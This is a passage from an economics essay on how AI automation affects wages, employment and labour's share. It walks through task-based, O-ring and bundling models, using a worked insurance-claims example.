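Acemoglu and Restrepo used 0.8 for American industries, which is more favourable to workers than the simplest version. When tasks are poor substitutes, labour's share rises if machines get cheaper at tasks they already do, but falls if they take over further tasks, because that reduces $\Gamma$. Handlers therefore gain when software settles windscreen claims more cheaply, but may lose when it can also settle the sublet flat claim.

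### Hard cases as the tasks above the threshold

If hard cases are the tasks above the threshold, then in the model they can become better paid without becoming harder. Customers spend a growing share of their money on them because everything else has become cheap. In the model, their pay also depends on which tasks machines can't do, and that can change quickly.

The model treats hard cases as ingredients of every product, but they usually aren't. Every claim needs a fraud check, so the check becomes more valuable when the rest of the processing gets cheaper. But an insurer can process a windscreen claim without handling a sublet-flat claim. The two are connected only because one policy covers both, and the insurer can reword the policy. Where customers buy routine and hard cases separately, they may respond to cheap routine service by going without the expensive kind. Someone might accept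 a standard will drafted by software instead of paying a lawyer for an unusual one. The elasticity could then be above 1, as in the last row of the table, where labour's share falls almost to zero. So people who handle leftover cases can't count on the shift in spending that protects people who do leftover tasks.

The model also has a single kind of worker, who can do any task above the threshold and earns the same wage everywhere. In practice, a clerk who registered claims may be unable to investigate fraud, in which case fraud investigators' pay can rise while the clerk looks for another job.

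### Which part of the job the machine takes

David Autor, who co-wrote the 2003 study of routine work, and Neil Thompson built a model around this difference in *Expertise* (2025). In the model, a worker can do any task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation combines expert tasks with ordinary ones, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

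When machines take the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the expert ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment grows. Pay and employment also both rise or fall with the number of tasks, because an occupation with less to do needs fewer people.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Bookkeeping software did the filing and arithmetic for accounting clerks and left them to solve problems in the accounts. Scanners and stock systems did the pricing and tracking for inventory clerks and left them to count and shelve goods.

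| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 | Average real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent and their number fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number grew by 175 percent.

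To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared US government lists of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. The lists word the same tasks differently, so they used a language model to match descriptions by meaning, then identified which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary text and belong to a particular field. By this measure, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with an 18 percent rise in its wages. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a 5 percent fall in employment relative to other occupations.

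These are averages, and individual occupations vary a great deal. On its own, the change in expertise explains only about 3.5 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations and a little over 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. The measure also misses some kinds of expertise. For example, it gives managers low scores because phrases like "improve efficiency" are made of common words.

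Employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms needed only so much bookkeeping, not because too few people qualified. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative to their own explanation. Average pay may also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left, and their estimates weren't precise enough to separate this from raises for the clerks who stayed. The 39 percent is an average for the clerks employed in 2018, who weren't necessarily the clerks of 1980, so it doesn't show how much of a raise workers can expect when software takes over the easy part of their job.

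Pay for the remaining work depends mainly on whether the cases software can't handle need an expert. If software fails on disputed inheritances and suspicious fires, the handlers who remain will be the most skilled, as with the accounting clerks. If it fails mainly on crumpled receipts and blurred photographs, almost anyone could do the work, and the job becomes more like the inventory clerk's. People who lose better jobs elsewhere may then compete for it and push pay down further.

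Automation's effect on pay can also change direction within one occupation. In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's stock systems first automated the thinking in warehouse work, and how its robots may now automate the physical part and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

The model assumes that every occupation keeps some ordinary tasks that machines can't do. It doesn't fit the collapse of employment in four occupations, including telephone operators, which Autor and Thompson attribute almost entirely to automation and international trade. If no tasks remain for people, neither prediction about pay is useful.

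### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Two people with the same job title may be good at different parts of the job. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how this affects pay when language models take over office work. They sorted about 19,000 detailed tasks into 38 groups and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each group. Workers spend more than half their time on a single group in only 2 percent of occupations.

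They then inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages recorded in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running survey of Americans. For example, if someone worked as a software engineer and later as an economist, the first wage shows how well they code. Economists both code and write, so the second wage then shows how well they write.

In the projection, automation hurts people who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information. Many leave for their next-best occupation and earn less. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay, spend more time on what they do best, and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who can now enter these jobs because the work no longer requires skills they lack.

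In the projection, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises mostly because different people hold the jobs. A claims office could therefore report higher average pay for handling hard cases while most of its former staff earn less elsewhere.

These are simulated effects of future automation, not observed wages, and they assume that the price of each occupation's output doesn't change. Freund and Mann's general-equilibrium version of the paper lets the rest of the economy adjust. Moderately exposed workers gain on average and highly exposed ones lose, with wide differences inside each occupation. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners gain more than high earners. If that is right, hard cases that involve calming an upset customer pay better than ones that involve interpreting a complicated policy.

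### When AI can do the hard cases too

So far, people have kept the hard cases because machines couldn't do them. According to the comparative-advantage argument, people could keep some work even if AI became better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Many readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone, but when he reposted the essay in 2026, he explained that he had only called that future possible.

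The argument needs computing power to be scarce, and it supports a good wage only if computing power is also expensive. In the earlier claims example, an hour of a person's work on hard claims saves half an hour of machine time. If the machine rents for $60 an hour because other customers want it for more valuable work, the insurer will pay the person up to $30 for that hour. If the rent falls to $4, the insurer will pay no more than $2, although the person still has a comparative advantage in hard claims.

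Several replies make this point about pay. In Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks. Barnett starts from a standard formula for output, $Y = A L^a K^b$, where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as buildings and machinery, and $A$ is the level of technology. The wage equals what one more worker adds:

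$$W = a A L^{a-1} K^b$$

AI that can do any job in effect increases labour, $L$. If $a = 0.6$ and AI increases labour a hundredfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to 16 percent of its old level. If $a + b = 1$ and capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage recovers completely. If production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, the wage recovers only partly. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital leaves the wage 37 percent lower.

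Barnett accepts that better technology raises $A$ and could outweigh all this for many years. He expects progress to slow eventually as it nears physical limits, and guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive. That number does not come from the formula, but the formula does show that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. Barnett notes that people could still live well on dividends or public support, but then their income wouldn't come from working on hard cases.

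Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. *Why I’m worried about job loss* objects that optimists tend to assume most workers have the kind of unspoken, detailed knowledge that complements AI. A senior fraud investigator may have plenty of it, but a newly hired claims handler probably does not.

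### Work that is not worth automating

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, co-author of the task model, works out what happens to pay if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which it could grow without, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps customer support.

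Restrepo shows that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still do some of it alongside machines. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay limited while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use computing power to produce it. Only supplementary work might stay entirely with people, because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

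In Restrepo's model, indispensable work attracts automation, even though people often feel secure because their work is indispensable. If an electricity grid depends on engineers to deal with rare faults, those faults hold back everything else, so automating the engineers' work is worth a great deal of computing power. People may keep handling odd complaints about hotel bookings for much longer.

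People whose skills machines can replicate earn

$$W = A \times \mathrm{CEU}$$

Here $\mathrm{CEU}$, for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replicate an hour of the person's most computationally demanding work. $A$ is now the output added by one more unit of computing power, and it settles at a constant level. In the claims example, $\mathrm{CEU}$ is half a machine-hour and $A$ is $60 per machine-hour, which gives the same $30 ceiling. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this ceiling, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Output grows with computing power while wages level off, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

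Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they were being paid outside. But individual workers can lose a lot, particularly if computing power is so plentiful that firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Someone with a scarce skill may earn a high wage while machines can't do one last task, then see that wage drop suddenly once they can. Patel suggested the same about the worker who supplies the last 1 percent of a job, and Restrepo's model shows how it could happen.

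Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compared this temporary premium with the high pay of electricians who build data centres. The comparison is loose, because a building boom would raise electricians' pay even without any automation. The headline also overstates the result. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and in the model, machines do some of every kind of work if all work is a bottleneck.

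*Discussion* by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), published alongside Restrepo's paper, is the most detailed reply to it. The three economists question the claim that workers as a group won't lose. That claim depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would also need materials such as rare earth minerals and would have to compete with AI firms for them. Restrepo accepts this limit but thinks AI would also help expand the supply of resources such as energy.

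The reply also points out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already have jobs in a partly automated economy. They could be better off than workers were before AI and still lose from further automation, especially if machines take over their most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they add to output.

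The reply is more encouraging for workers on timing. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and argue that many tasks would cost far more to give to AI than to people. They cite an estimate that in computer vision (software that interprets images), employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. People could therefore keep working on hard cases long after a machine has learned to do them, but only while they cost less than the machine, so the falling price of automation would also limit the pay they could ask for.

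## When one weak step can spoil the whole product

The models of pay in the last section cover how much work people and machines do but leave out how well they do it. Quality matters a great deal when one bad step can ruin the product. If machines do all the other steps well, the product's value depends on how well a person does the remaining one. Some economists argue that partial automation can therefore raise pay.

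### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, and its seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a single joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed and let hot gas escape. It found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. The seals were O-rings, cheap rubber loops that had hardened in the cold the night before.

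Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around this kind of failure. Making a product takes $n$ tasks. A worker's quality at a task, $q$, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five times, or someone who always leaves a small flaw that takes 5 percent off the price. Leaving aside machinery and other capital, expected output is

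$$Y = nB \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $B$ is output per worker when everyone's work is perfect.

Because the qualities multiply, small lapses in each task can greatly reduce the product's value. If ten people each do one of ten tasks with a $q$ of 0.99, the product keeps 90 percent of its value, but with a $q$ of 0.9 it keeps only 35 percent. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace one good one, so the firm can't make up for low quality by hiring more people.

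The benefit of doing one task better depends on the quality of all the others. If one worker's quality rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the product gains 1.9 percent of its maximum value when the other nine tasks are at 0.9, but 4.6 percent when they are at 0.99. Kremer used this to explain why skilled people tend to work together. A firm whose workers rarely make mistakes gains the most from hiring another careful person, so it offers the highest pay. His examples include secretaries, who earn more at major law firms than at local ones, though he accepted that such patterns can have other causes.

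Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, applied the model to automation by treating machines as doing some of the steps in production. When machines make their steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Autor gave this as one reason why two centuries of labour-saving inventions have not put most people out of work.

The benefit goes mainly to people who do their step well. When the other nine tasks are at 0.9, raising a worker's $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 12 percent of the product's maximum value. When the others are at 0.99, it adds 27 percent. So a careless worker loses more of the product's value as the machines improve. Kremer remarks that a bricklayer whose skill doesn't match the rest of the crew's might even be worth a negative wage.

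Autor also points out that, to benefit, workers have to be able to do the tasks that machines make more valuable. An expert with a shovel who can't drive an excavator will earn less as excavators spread. The remaining skill has to be scarce too. In Autor's extreme example, a study of American estate agents found that when house prices rose, so many newcomers joined the trade that they wiped out the gain in average pay.

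### Gans and Goldfarb's model

In Kremer's basic model, each task has its own worker. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead considers one worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) goes through the model step by step.

The job has $n$ tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. If the worker spends $h_s$ hours on a task, its quality is $a h_s$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity, so twice the time gives twice the quality. The worker has $h$ hours in total. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine, which does the task at a fixed quality $\theta$ and takes none of the worker's time.

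The worker does best by dividing the time equally. With ten hours and two tasks, for example, five hours on each gives $5 \times 5 = 25$, while six and four gives 24. Before automation, each task therefore gets $h/n$ hours, and output is

$$Y_0 = \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

Now suppose machines take over $k$ of the tasks. The worker divides the same $h$ hours among the other $n-k$, so each gets $h/(n-k)$ hours, and output becomes

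$$Y_k = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

If $q_0 = ah/n$ is the old manual quality, the change in output is

$$\frac{Y_k}{Y_0} = \left(\frac{\theta}{q_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{n}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

The first factor is what the product gains or loses because machines now do $k$ tasks. The second is the focus effect, which is the gain from the extra time the worker spends on the remaining tasks. Output rises if

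$$\frac{\theta}{q_0} > \left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

The right-hand side is always below 1 while the worker still has tasks to do, so a machine can be worse than the person it replaces and still raise output. In a job with ten tasks, the numbers are:

| Tasks that machines do | Lowest machine quality that raises output, as a share of old manual quality | Output if machines match old manual quality (old output = 1) | Output if machines reach 60 percent of it |
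|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 32 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 54% | 39 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 77% | 10 | 0.1 |

In a job with ten tasks, using a mediocre machine for a few of them helps, but using it for nine is disastrous, because its flaws multiply while fewer human tasks remain to benefit from the extra time. Even when machines do each task as well as the worker used to, output is highest when they do six. The worker then spends two and a half times as long as before on each of the other four, and does them much better than a machine would.

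#### Why firms automate in lumps

Automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. Suppose each machine's rent is four times the value of what the worker originally produced. If the machines reach 91 percent of manual quality, the firm does best to automate nothing. At 93 percent, the first machine alone would add only 1.4 times the original output and would still lose money, but if the firm already had four machines, a fifth would add 6.2 times the original output. The firm's best choice is therefore to install five at once, so a small, steady improvement in the technology takes it from no automation to automating half the job.

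Other models also find that automation comes in lumps, but for different reasons. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms hand consecutive steps over to AI together, as a chain. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. So a firm that gets little benefit from its first AI tools could be far from automating a job or close to automating most of it.

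#### What workers can gain

If rent per automated task were four times the original output and machines were as good as the worker used to be, the firm would automate six tasks. Output would be 39 times its old level, and after rent of 24, the worker and the firm would have 15 to share, up from 1. Workers' income can therefore rise even when machines do most of their old tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the scores add up the tasks AI could do.

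Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on an economics blog, concludes that "the share of labor is unlikely to collapse". The paper's abstract, however, is about labour income, which can move in the opposite direction from labour's share. In the example, labour's share falls from 100 percent before the firm rents any machines to at most 39 percent afterwards, even if the worker receives the whole 15.

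### The last task

A reader commenting on Imas's essay uses the model to warn office workers that they will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The reader expects firms to leave a job alone until other companies have developed ways to automate nearly all of it, and then to replace the workers almost overnight. In jobs whose tasks don't depend on each other, firms would replace a few workers at a time, giving the others some notice.

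In the model, a machine has to do the last task better than any earlier one to match the worker. A worker with one task left out of ten spends ten times as long on it as before and does it ten times as well, so a machine that only matched the old manual quality would cut output by nine-tenths. But the firm saves no wages until it automates the last task, when it saves the worker's entire wage. The higher the wage has risen, the more the firm saves. Gans accepts that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a real prospect, because the worker may be contributing more than ever while the firm has a better alternative.

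Imas uses the same reasoning to predict which jobs firms will automate first. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm spends the money and still needs the worker, but if the job has no other tasks, the firm no longer needs anyone. Imas therefore expects firms to try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, even if AI has hardly affected those jobs yet.

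Imas uses long-haul trucking as an example. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and much of the job is moving the truck safely from one place to another while other people load and unload it. Management consultants research, analyse data, design presentations, coordinate a team and talk to clients. They are far more exposed to AI than truck drivers by the usual measures, but a consultant who spends less time on slides can spend more time with clients. On this argument, truck drivers have more to fear from AI.

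The prediction depends on how finely someone divides a job into tasks. Kremer noticed this difficulty in his own model. A waiter's job could count as one task with a $q$ of 0.97, or as three tasks (ordering, serving and payment) with a $q$ of about 0.99 each. The choice makes no difference in Kremer's model, because $0.99^3$ is about 0.97, but it matters a lot in Gans and Goldfarb's. If machines take over half of a job and match the worker's old quality, output doubles if the job has two tasks and rises 32-fold if it has ten. The minimum machine quality for automation to raise output is 50 percent in both cases, because it depends only on the share of tasks that machines do. Gans and Goldfarb's model is therefore better for predicting whether partial automation raises output than for predicting by how much.

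Counting tasks also leaves out the variety of cases within each one. Driving may be a single task, but it includes both a motorway in sunshine and an icy yard at night. Self-driving trucks on a few well-chosen routes don't yet put all drivers out of work, but they could reduce the number of jobs one route at a time, with a few remote specialists helping the trucks that get stuck.

### When quality has a ceiling

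In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who spends ten times as long on a task does it ten times as well, however good the work already was. In Kremer's model, $q$ normally can't exceed 1, because a product can't keep more than all of its value. Many real tasks have a similar limit. For example, once a clerk has copied a policy number correctly, spending another hour on it won't improve the result.

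Suppose a worker does ten tasks, each with a $q$ of 0.98, so the product keeps about 82 percent of its value. Machines then take over nine tasks at the same quality, and the worker concentrates on the tenth and makes it perfect. The product now keeps 83 percent of its value, an improvement of 2 percent. The model without a ceiling on quality gives a tenfold increase.

The ceiling also raises the standard the machines must meet. In the original model, machines doing nine tasks can be 23 percent worse than the worker and still raise output. With the ceiling, they can be only 0.2 percent worse, because the worker can improve the last task by just 2 percent to make up for it. The last task is also much less protected from automation, since a machine only has to do it right nearly every time, rather than match a superhuman level of care.

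The focus effect is therefore strongest in work that people do far from perfectly, often because they are short of time. A lawyer, for instance, might find a better strategy for a case with each extra day of thought. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin make a similar point about podcasters in Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, which discusses Kremer's paper. A podcaster with millions of listeners has good reason to spend freed time on better research, but extra quality brings much less reward where the work is already good enough.

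Extra time doesn't improve every task, even when there is room for improvement. Benzell compares workers to basketball players, who need both height and agility. If height stopped mattering, tall players couldn't turn their extra height into agility. A claims handler with a whole morning for a grieving family won't necessarily be kinder than one with half an hour. Workers may also take the extra time as leisure, as Benzell notes, or spend it as Gans's software engineer does, refining a favourite tool in the hours that AI saves.

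Cheap machine work can also make human care less valuable. Kremer considers a version of his model in which workers do tasks one after another and can spot a defective item before wasting more work on it. In Rembrandt's studio, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. The most skilled people work on the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most valuable material. If software can produce everything up to the last stage for a few cents, a spoiled attempt costs little and the firm can start again. Care is therefore worth less from a person who signs off an AI-written letter than it was from Rembrandt, unless the bad letter reaches the customer.

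#### More output and more jobs

The model has one worker with a fixed number of hours, so it can't show how many workers a firm will keep. A firm may spend the saved time on better work for each customer, which keeps the staff busy if customers will pay for it. If it instead serves more customers with the same staff, jobs depend on the demand calculation described earlier.

Jobs can therefore fall even as output per worker rises, and Gans and Goldfarb's claim about exposure scores holds only where demand grows enough. Evidence on the focus effect itself would have to come from inside workplaces. Gans suggests recording how workers divide their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and the quality of the tasks they keep.

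Benzell and Fradkin think the O-ring model fits individual workers much better than whole economies, and rate its importance at about 80 percent for individuals and 20 to 30 percent for economies. These are rough guesses, but their reasoning is sound. A worker can't easily replace a personal weakness, while an economy can find another way to make the product. When the shuttle was the only way for American astronauts to reach space, its weakest part could stop all their flights. Now there are several kinds of spacecraft, and a fault in one doesn't ground the others.

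### Tasks in series and cases in parallel

The O-ring argument is about tasks that go into the same product. In an old string of Christmas lights, the current runs through each bulb in turn, so one dead bulb darkens the whole string. That is a series circuit. The lights in a house are in parallel, so the bedroom stays lit when the kitchen bulb fails. The steps of one insurance claim are in series, but separate claims are in parallel. A badly handled fire claim doesn't spoil the settlement of a cracked windscreen. The output of the whole claims office is therefore a sum of products:

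$$Y = \sum_{j} v_j \times q_{j1} \times q_{j2} \times \cdots \times q_{jn}$$

where $v_j$ is the value of claim $j$ if every step goes right, and the $q$s are the qualities of its steps. Better work on one claim raises only that claim's term.

Suppose first that a person makes the final call on each of the office's 1,000 weekly claims. If the software's steps together preserve 70 percent of each claim's value, raising the quality of the calls from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 70 perfect claims a week. If they preserve 95 percent, the same improvement is worth 95. Better software makes the skill of the person making the call more valuable, as in Kremer's model.

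Now suppose the software settles 950 claims alone and people handle the other 50 from start to finish. If the quality of their work rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the office gains the equivalent of five perfectly handled claims. The gain would be the same if the software handled its 950 badly, or if other people handled them. Automating 95 percent of the claims has therefore not made a person's attention to the remaining 5 percent any more valuable.

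The office also has little reason to keep all its staff and give each hard claim more time. If it kept the full 500 hours a week it used to need, each hard claim would get ten hours instead of two. Even if this raised the quality from 0.8 to a perfect 1, the office would gain ten claims' worth of output, or 1 percent of its volume, for 400 extra hours of work. A fire claim may matter twenty times as much as a windscreen claim, which would make the extra care worth twenty times as much, but that care was worth just as much before the office bought the software.

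*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), shows the same difference for an entire economy. While some tasks still need people, output is a product of computing power and labour, and the value of an extra hour of work grows as fast as output. Once computers can do every task, output is a sum, and an extra hour of work adds only a fixed amount, as in Restrepo's model. Autor calls people "merely an additive term" in the second situation. People who handle hard cases can be in that position much earlier, while machines still can't do their work, because the routine cases never depended on them.

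Whether a worker and the machines are in series or in parallel depends on what happens to the machines' finished work if the worker does badly or stays at home. If that work loses its value, they are in series, and better machines make the worker more valuable. If it keeps its value, for example because customers still get their money on time, they are in parallel. A high success rate on routine cases isn't enough to tell which applies. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews within organisations, points out that such a rate doesn't even show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.

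The O-ring model does apply within a single hard claim. When a flat burns down, someone has to find the lease, read the policy, judge the fire report and decide whether to pay. If software does the first two reliably, the handler has more time for judgement, and that judgement is worth more because a missing document no longer spoils a correct decision. This is a good reason to expect AI tools to make specialists more productive, but the number of specialists still depends on how many such claims there are and how long each one takes.

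### When one failure ruins the whole service

Separate cases do depend on each other if one failure can shut down the entire service. A hypothetical robotaxi company, for example, would lose its permit after one serious accident. Its cars meet 1,000 dangerous situations a year, handling 950 alone and passing 50 to people. The company keeps its permit only if all 1,000 go well, so their reliabilities multiply, as those of the tasks do in Kremer's model.

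Suppose people deal safely with 99 percent of the hard situations, and better training would raise this to 99.9 percent, so that the chance of all 50 going well would rise from 61 to 95 percent. If the software fails in one routine situation in a thousand, the company will probably lose its permit anyway, and the training raises its chance of keeping the permit by only 13 percentage points. If the software fails in one routine situation in a hundred thousand, the training raises that chance by 34 points. In this example, automating the routine cases well makes care on the rare ones more valuable.

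This affects how much the company will pay for skill much more than how many people it needs. Fifty situations a year can't keep many specialists busy, and in Kremer's model a larger number of mediocre specialists can't replace a few excellent ones. The company would therefore employ a few very well-paid people. The same calculation also gives it more reason to avoid the dangerous situations, for example by keeping the cars off the road in fog.

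Few services are this fragile. An insurer that mishandles one claim usually pays compensation, and its other customers notice nothing. Some failures do partial damage, such as a scandal that drives away a tenth of the customers. The cases are then still linked, though more weakly, because a service with more satisfied customers has more to lose.

### When a person must be there throughout

Handling rare cases also becomes part of producing every unit of output if there is no time to fetch help. If an aircraft could need a pilot within seconds, the pilot has to be on board for the entire flight, so passengers on every flight pay for one to be there. The same is true if the law requires a person on site, or if a firm can't tell which cases are hard and so has a person look at them all, as hospitals may have to with radiology scans.

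Requiring a pilot on every flight protects jobs well, since the hours of work grow with the number of flights, however rarely the machine fails. But it doesn't bring the pay rise in Gans and Goldfarb's model, because the focus effect requires time that the worker can move to other tasks. A pilot who has to stay ready can't use the quiet hours to improve their work in the few seconds that matter, and the airline saves no wages by automating the rest. Firms therefore have a strong reason to remove the need for a person on the spot. With someone in every car, a robotaxi company would need 30 to 40 minutes of labour for each ride, instead of the 1.8 minutes of remote help that Waymo's figures imply.

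## When hard cases can be split off from easy ones

An airline that knew in advance which flights would need a pilot could fly the others without one. Hard cases therefore protect the jobs of people who do routine work only while a firm can't separate those cases from easy ones. To separate them, an insurance claims office has to spot an odd claim before the software settles it wrongly, give a handler the background, and decide who is responsible for the outcome.

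### Recognising a hard case in time

Suppose the software gives each of the 1,000 weekly claims a confidence score, and the office passes the lowest-scoring claims to handlers. If the score is a good guide to difficulty, the 140 lowest-scoring claims might include 45 of the 50 hard ones. The other 95 are routine, and a handler who needs three minutes to recognise each as routine spends less than five hours a week on them.

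If the software is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, its confidence score doesn't help find the hard claims. Picking 140 claims by score would then catch only seven hard ones, and handlers would have to look at 900 claims to catch 45.

| How the office chooses claims for a person to see | Claims seen | Hard claims caught | Hard claims missed | Hours spent on routine claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
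| Useful score, few claims passed on | 140 | 45 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Useful score, many claims passed on | 429 | 49 | 1 | 19 |
| Useless score | 900 | 45 | 5 | 42.75 |
| No score, everything checked | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |

The software gets the same 5 percent of claims wrong in every row. The third row requires nine times as much checking as the first only because the software is worse at identifying those claims.

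Even with a useful score, the last few hard claims take a long time to find. Going from 45 hard claims to 49 means checking 285 more routine ones, or about three and a half hours of work for each extra hard claim. An insurer will accept that work if a missed claim is a fraudulent fire claim, but not if the typical miss is a $50 overpayment on a windscreen. The table also overstates how many hard claims would be caught, because handlers would overlook some of those they check.

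False alarms can use up much of the time that software saves. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each flag is real.

Some cases become hard only partway through, so no score at the start could identify them. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives the example of a customer who calls about an apparently ordinary bug but turns out to have a much harder problem with the account. A firm can still pass the call to a person once the problem appears, but that person will have missed the beginning.

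### Handing over the context

Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. Its human agents were still better than the model at sensing what customers left unsaid and at avoiding exchanges that end up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that the firm didn't separate this work from the routine part because constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much.

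A rough calculation gives the point at which that is true. If software takes the routine cases, people save the time $t$ that each one used to take. They lose an extra time $c$ on every hard case, because they have to read the file and ask the customer to explain again. Splitting the work saves labour if

$$c < t \times \frac{1-h}{h}$$

where $h$ is the share of cases that are hard. For routine calls of five minutes, the handover can take up to 7.5 minutes if 40 percent of calls are hard, 20 minutes if 20 percent are, and 95 minutes if 5 percent are. In the claims office, routine claims used to take 400 hours a week and there are 50 hard ones, so a handover would have to waste eight hours per hard claim before the split stopped paying.

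So the rarer hard cases are, the less the difficulty of handing them over matters, and the less they protect routine jobs. The Hangzhou manager may still be right if difficult calls are common, or if clumsy handovers drive customers away, a loss the formula leaves out. Handovers are also getting cheaper, since software can summarise a call for the person who takes it over.

Splitting a case also makes it harder to say who is to blame when something goes wrong. Garicano cites an argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that when several people produce something jointly, outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, the bank relying on the audit still wants a person it can hold to account. An insurer can solve this for windscreen claims by paying for its software's mistakes, but that doesn't work where the law requires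 a named professional.

### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help a worker with one task while the worker still supplies the whole service, or do that task alone and leave a person to supply the other. The cost of separating the tasks determines which happens.

A job is a weak bundle if its tasks can easily be separated. AI then takes over one task, and the job narrows to the other. According to Owens, Garicano expects the workers who used to do the automated task to crowd into the remaining one, and the extra supply to lower its price.

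Suppose 100 advisers serve 1,000 clients a week, spending half their time preparing files and half meeting clients. Once software prepares the files, they have time to serve 2,000. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price has to fall to a quarter of its original level to attract that many clients, so total revenue halves, even before software costs. If the elasticity is 2, the price falls by only 29 percent and revenue grows by 41 percent. With inelastic demand, either pay drops or advisers leave. If the price stayed the same, 50 advisers could serve the original 1,000 clients. This is why, in the model, AI starts to displace workers in weak bundles only once demand is inelastic enough.

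If separating hard cases from easy ones is expensive, the bundle is strong. AI makes the worker better at the job, the customer still buys the whole service from a person, and that person keeps a larger share of the revenue. A strong bundle keeps a person involved in every unit of output, but it may not preserve every job. If AI also halves the time each client takes, 50 advisers can serve the 1,000 clients who previously needed 100.

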